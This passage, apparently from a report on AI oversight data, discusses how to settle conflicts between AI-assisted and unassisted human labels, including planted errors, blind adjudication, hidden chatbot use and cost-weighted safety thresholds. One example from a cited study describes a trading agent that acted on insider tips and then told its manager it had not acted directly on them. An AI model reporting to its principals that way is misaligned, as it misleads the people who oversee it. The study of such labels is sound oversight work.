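The two studies also suggest that a formula fitted to one group of raters may not suit another. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave it roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Once the true answer was taken into account, the radiologists' information overlapped a great deal with the AI's, but the fact-checkers' overlapped little.

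Raters who know how a formula will use their reports may also change them, and Agarwal and colleagues warn of such strategic reporting in the fact-checking study. For example, a rater who expects the formula to discount a mild objection could exaggerate it. The right weights will also change as models improve. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone.

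### What separate collection loses

The main objection to separate collection is that raters can't learn from the assistant. If three raters don't know Jenner's date, no formula can extract it from their labels. A formula that works well will give the model more weight than people on dates, because the model is more accurate there, and will mostly return the model's answer. The human labels then provide almost no check on the model, although any of those raters could have confirmed the date within a minute of reading the critique.

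This objection is strong when the assistant supplies evidence that people can check. In the study by Jain and colleagues, keeping new raters away from the search results and quotations would have lowered accuracy on the hardest sentences by about 6 points. The objection is weaker when the assistant supplies only a verdict or a probability, because a formula can use a number at least as well as a person. The radiologists and fact-checkers saw only probabilities, so neither study shows that collecting judgments separately is better than giving people evidence.

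Raters who share evidence can still make overlapping errors. If all five see the same extract from the agent's log, and it omits the line showing that the second backup failed, all five may make the same mistake. But each rater has to read and judge the extract, so someone is more likely to notice a problem than if all five saw only the word "safe".

The experts in *EduPanel* labelled each item before and after seeing help, which partly avoids the choice between assisted and unassisted labels. A formula can combine the first labels with the model's verdict, and the second labels show what the evidence changed.

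Another possibility is to give raters different help. If each of the five raters in the earlier example had a different assistant, and the assistants' errors were unrelated, a likelihood ratio of 420 would be correct. Real models share too many errors for that, as the correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggests, but different assistants would still make the raters more independent than a shared one would. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and fact-checking studies, suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using. For the backup plan, such an assistant might search the hundreds of pages of the log that hardly anyone opens and leave the proposal to the raters.

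## Rules for settling a conflict between the two labels

Some assisted and unassisted labels will conflict no matter how well the developer designs the AI assistance. The developer needs a rule for choosing between them, preferably one fixed before anyone sees which labels it would select.

### Six candidate rules

| Rule | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The assisted label prevails | Help corrects more labels than it spoils on this kind of task | Raters can't detect the assistant's mistakes, or the label should record reactions without help |
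| The unassisted label prevails | Raters can judge the item alone, or their unaided reaction is what matters | Raters lack a fact that the assistant would have given them |
| The majority of all labels prevails | Raters make mostly unrelated mistakes | Several raters copied one assistant, or one condition has more raters |
| An expert decides | The expert is right more often than either label | The expert sees the assistant's verdict, lacks context, or has to settle a matter of taste |
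| Weights learned from items with reference labels | A correct answer exists, and new items resemble the sample | The labels record preferences, or the assistant or raters have changed |
| Keep both labels and record how each was made | Whoever uses the data can still choose sensibly | Someone needs a single answer now, or a later user discards the record |

Choosing a rule for each task can settle many more conflicts correctly than applying one rule to every task. Suppose a project has 100 conflicts about dates and 100 about the contents of agents' logs, and the assisted label is right in 90 of the date conflicts but only 40 of the log conflicts. Always using the assisted label settles 130 of the 200 correctly, and always using the unassisted label settles 70. Using the assisted label for dates and the unassisted label for logs settles 150.

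An expert who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of task would settle 170 conflicts correctly. If the developer instead accepted the assisted label on dates and gave the expert only the logs, 175 would be settled correctly, with half the work for the expert. An expert improves the labels only on tasks where they are right more often than the more accurate of the two labels.

Learning weights requires correct answers to check the labels against, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically have no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things. Even for factual questions, a separate weight for each task may rest on very few conflicts. If the assisted label was correct in 12 of 15 conflicts on one task but in only 52% overall, 80% is probably too high an estimate for that task. A common remedy is to pull estimates from small samples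 towards the overall rate, for example by adding 30 imaginary conflicts in which the assisted label is correct 52% of the time. The estimate becomes (12 + 0.52 × 30)/(15 + 30), or 61%. The right number of imaginary conflicts depends on how much the tasks differ.

### What developers and dataset builders do

Published projects mostly avoid the problem by collecting only one kind of human label. Liu and colleagues use assisted labels as their gold standard. Their annotators must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, so they at least have evidence to judge. The team uses the gold labels to choose the best version of its reward model and as examples for the language models that label its training data. If AI help biased the gold labels, the bias could reach both the training data and the test that might have revealed it.

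*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a project that tried both assisted and unassisted annotation. Two annotators reviewed a language model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 pieces of text, and later labelled text without seeing the model's answers. When they could see the model's labels, the annotators agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80% of the time. Agreement was only slightly lower without them, but the work took about 50% longer, so the project used the assisted procedure for another 160 pieces. The small difference is weak evidence that the annotators weren't just copying the model's labels. But 40 pieces are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and agreement doesn't show whether the labels were right.

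In a project that extracted greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, Beck found that having non-experts adjudicate a language model's labels could substantially reduce specialists' work. A developer could similarly send most conflicts to trained non-experts and pass only those they can't resolve to experts.

Developers also distinguish between AI help they supply and AI help that raters find for themselves. OpenAI built CriticGPT to assist its raters, but Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors lost their jobs for using AI in this work. These policies are compatible because a developer can record and test the help it supplies but can't correct for help it doesn't know about.

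### Collecting labels that can be compared

The developer can find out which label is usually right by randomly assigning raters to work with or without help and collecting the same number of labels per item in each condition. Raters may learn techniques from the assistant and keep using them without it, as may have happened in the study by Jain and colleagues. It is therefore safer to keep each rater in one condition or have them do their unassisted items first.

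If time allows, assisted raters should record an answer before they see any help. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether this preserves useful human corrections. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so the developer can ask a random half of the assisted raters for a first answer and check whether that half's final labels differ from the other half's.

The developer then needs reference labels for a sample of conflicts in each type of task, to count assistance gains and losses there.

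### Planting wrong suggestions

If an assistant is usually right, ordinary work reveals little about how raters respond to its mistakes. An assistant with a 5% error rate makes only about 50 mistakes in 1,000 items, and the developer may not know which ones they are. The developer can learn faster by planting wrong suggestions on items with known answers.

Suppose raters give up a right answer on 20 of 50 planted items, an estimated rate of 40% (95% interval about 28% to 54%). If the assistant is actually wrong on 5% of items, and raters working alone would get 60% of those right, its help turns about 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 1.2%, of all labels from right to wrong. To be worthwhile, it has to correct more than 1.2% of labels.

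This calculation assumes that planted mistakes are as convincing as real ones, so the best mistakes to plant are the assistant's own past ones, shown with the explanations it gave at the time. Mistakes a person invents for the test may be easier or harder to notice.

Planting errors may also make raters more careful than usual, because they see more mistakes. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of items and the developer plants errors on another 5%, raters see twice as many. Planting errors at a low rate over a longer period avoids most of this effect. The developer should tell raters in advance that some suggestions will be deliberately wrong, and has to keep the raters' labels on those items out of the training data.

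For safety labels, the most useful planted error is a false reassurance. The assistant tells the rater that a plan is safe when the developer knows it isn't, and the developer counts how many raters still object.

### Adjudicating without knowing who had help

An adjudicator should see the whole item, the evidence behind each label, and the two labels in random order, but should not be told which annotator had AI help. An adjudicator who knows this might favour the assisted label as better informed or the unassisted one as more independent, and the decision would then reflect their opinion of AI.

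Removing the word "assisted" may not hide which rater had assistance, because raters' explanations often repeat the assistant's wording. An adjudicator who sees the assistant's full critique also becomes another assisted rater. It is better to reduce both sides' reasons to checkable claims, such as "Jenner's first test was in 1796" or "this line of the log records a second copy". The adjudicator should also be able to open the full source, in case the selected lines leave something out.

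Missing context can make a mistaken objection seem reasonable. In one case from Shi and colleagues, a user asked whether any studies had found harmful effects of music on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether they resembled something in a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Claude Sonnet commented that the film question seemed out of place, and all three raters who saw its comments chose the other reply. Neither group could see the earlier conversation, which presumably mentioned the film. An adjudicator with the same shortened text would probably have agreed with Claude Sonnet.

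Other conflicts come from an unclear rule. A trading agent in the same study bought shares after repeated tips from an insider. It messaged its manager about the tips but said it had not acted directly on them. The reference label is "not deceptive", because the message disclosed the tips. Three unassisted raters agreed, while three who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers called the message deceptive, though with less confidence. The reference label seems disputable because the agent's denial is hard to believe. The people who wrote the rule have to decide whether a partial disclosure can be deceptive, since rereading the message won't settle the conflict.

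Adjudicators should also be tested on items with known answers. Beck found that people who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate when they reviewed answers described as AI-generated, which is a reason to expect adjudicators to differ. But a sceptic might also reject good answers, so test results are a better basis for choosing adjudicators than their stated attitudes. The form should make both labels equally easy to choose, because people in Beck's experiment corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took more typing.

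The adjudicator should also review a random sample of items on which the two labels agree. If the labels agree but are wrong on 8% of items, settling every conflict correctly will still leave 8% of the dataset wrong.

### Unequal panels and lost answers

A comparison of assisted and unassisted labels can go wrong before anyone tries to settle the conflicts. A recording mistake reversed the apparent effect of assistance for Shi and colleagues, and left them with 7.26 unassisted ratings per search question but only about 3.15 assisted ones.

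The size of the panel alone can easily have such an effect. Individual unassisted raters got 71.2% of the search questions held back for testing right. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a majority of three would have been right about 80% of the time and a majority of seven about 89%. The four extra raters could therefore have added 9 points to the unassisted score without anyone judging better. (Unassisted committees still scored higher than assisted ones on these test questions after the correction, so panel size doesn't explain the whole difference.)

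Larger panels also look more consistent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with individual human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, using the majority vote raised agreement by an average of 0.08, even though the texts, instructions and model answers were the same.

A second mistake gave assistance a false advantage on the cultural questions. Unassisted raters typed their true-or-false answers freely, and some wrote "1. TRUE" when the program that read the answers accepted only a colon after the number. The program discarded 25.8% of their ratings, compared with 0.08% for raters using subtask delegation, whose form restricted what they could enter. Shi and colleagues found that these lost ratings accounted for most of subtask delegation's apparent advantage on those questions.

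The developer can detect both mistakes by counting the usable ratings per item in each condition before looking at accuracy. If one condition has more ratings per item, drawing the same number at random from each condition makes the comparison fair. Giving all annotators the same answer form prevents most of the format problem.

### When "unassisted" raters use AI anyway

The comparison also fails if the unassisted raters have secretly used a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. It flagged 15 of the 46 summaries under a strict setting and 21 under a looser one, so they estimated that workers had used AI for 33 to 46% of them. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without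 pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms. But the sample was small, and summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot.

Later estimates vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in 2025 and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk as using AI, and 8% on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. When they asked a new group of 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign of it, although a drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. Similar restrictions in the summarising task reduced AI use but didn't eliminate it, according to their review.

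*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, which probably helps explain why surveys of workers seem more alarming. In one survey of about 800 Prolific users, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work.

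The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the study couldn't observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week.

Fully automated responses seem to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little evidence of AI agents on most platforms. Mechanical Turk was the exception at 16%, though older scripted bots were the more likely cause there.

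Hidden help usually makes the two conditions look more alike. If a share m of the "unassisted" labels were made with help that had the same effect as the official assistant, the measured difference is (1 − m) times the true one. A true difference of 10 points would be measured as 9.9 if m = 1% and as 1.6 if m = 84%, and in the second case the developer could easily conclude that assistance does nothing. Hidden help can also have a different effect from the official assistant, for instance when a chatbot gives only a verdict and the official assistant shows only quotations.

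A low average rate of AI use is less reassuring for a small panel, because a few people account for most of the use. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The household-robot tasks had 11 unassisted raters and three labels per item. If the raters shared the work equally, one habitual chatbot user among them would have labeled 27% of the items.

AI use is hardest to detect in the kind of work labelling involves. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included AI help with a choice, rating or exact answer, but Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. Workers also had little financial reason to stop using AI, since every worker was paid in the 60 submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited it and a payment decision was on record.

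Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking for signs of AI use across each worker's whole record. For clicked labels, a developer could include some questions on which popular chatbots make a mistake that people rarely make. One such answer proves little, but someone who gives many is probably using a chatbot. The instructions should also specify what counts as help. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help on the robot tasks, but the other instructions they checked didn't say whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did.

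### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Choosing the label that is more likely to be right makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For safety labels they often aren't. Let p be the probability that an output or action is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

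p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should treat an item as unsafe when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. When the two labels are about equally likely to be correct, that probability is near 50%, so the developer should act on the "unsafe" label, whether or not the annotator who gave it had AI assistance.

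Shi and colleagues report that in the household-robot tasks, committees without help correctly identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans as unsafe. This fell to 81.2% with Top-N, which offered candidate answers, and to 84.9% with subtask delegation. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so overall accuracy on the test items fell much less, from 84.7% to 82.6% with Top-N and 84.1% with subtask delegation.

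Suppose help only ever changed "unsafe" labels to "safe" ones. When the unassisted committee rejects a plan and the assisted committee accepts it, the odds that the plan is unsafe are

(share of plans that are unsafe / share that are safe) × (d / s),

where d is the fall in accuracy on unsafe plans and s is the rise on safe ones. Shi and colleagues don't give s. If half the plans were unsafe, the overall accuracies imply that it was about 4 points with either method. This is a rough estimate, but it allows us to calculate how the odds would change in a project where unsafe plans are rarer:

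| Share of plans that are unsafe | Chance that the disputed plan is unsafe, Top-N | Chance that it is unsafe, subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 57% |
| 10% | 18% | 13% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.3% |

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the unassisted rejection should stand in the first two rows, even though the plan is probably safe in the second. If only 1% of plans are unsafe, the developer should accept the assisted label unless a miss is at least 50 times as harmful with Top-N, or about 75 times with subtask delegation. Which label should prevail therefore depends on how common unsafe plans are and how much damage they do, as well as on the drop on unsafe plans.

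These figures are uncertain for several reasons. Random changes in both directions would probably bring the odds closer to the underlying share of unsafe plans. The 11 unassisted raters may have been unusually careful. Some reference labels are debatable, such as one that requires a robot to refuse to slice a potato "without guidance".

Developers should use the threshold to decide when to act, not which label to record in the dataset. Stopping a plan with an 18% chance of being unsafe may be wise, but recording all such plans as "unsafe" would make 82% of those labels wrong. If a developer trains a classifier on those labels and then applies a cautious threshold to its output, the developer has counted the harm of a miss twice. It is better to record the probability, or both labels, and weigh the harm from each kind of error only when deciding what to do.

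The developer can also use the losses from a miss and a false alarm to decide whether to adjudicate. Without adjudication, the developer chooses the label with the lower expected loss. A perfect adjudicator removes that loss, so it saves the smaller of p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If a plan has an 18% chance of being unsafe (p = 0.18), a miss loses 10 and a false alarm loses 1, these are 1.8 and 0.82. Perfect adjudication is then worthwhile if it costs less than 0.82 in the same units.

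### Settling the three conflicts

For the two replies about smallpox, the assisted label prevails because an adjudicator can confirm that the date in one reply is wrong and will find no errors in the plain reply. If a sample of similar conflicts shows that the assisted label nearly always prevails in disputes about dates, the developer can accept it in those disputes without checking each one.

When the labels disagree about the plan to delete the backups, the developer first has to check the rule. If the rule forbids deleting customer data without permission and nobody gave permission, the unassisted label of "unsafe" prevails, no matter how many copies of the data exist.

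If the rule concerns only the risk of losing data, the label depends on whether the second copy exists and works. Suppose the assistant is right in 99% of such reports, and losing the data would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying the deletion. Deleting is then justified only if the chance of loss is below about 0.1%. Here it is 1%, so the developer should stop the plan for now. Someone can look at the other server and try to restore a few files. If that works, the assisted label of "safe" prevails. If nobody can check, the plan stays on hold, and the dataset should keep both labels and mark the item unresolved.

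For the two consoling replies, an adjudicator has nothing to look up and would only add another opinion. If the label is meant to show how people react to the replies as they stand, the developer uses the unassisted labels and stores the assisted ones separately, with the comment that those raters saw. If six of ten unassisted raters prefer the more sympathetic reply, the developer should train the reward model on the 60–40 split. Adding the assisted votes would move that split by an amount that depends on how many assisted raters the developer happened to hire.
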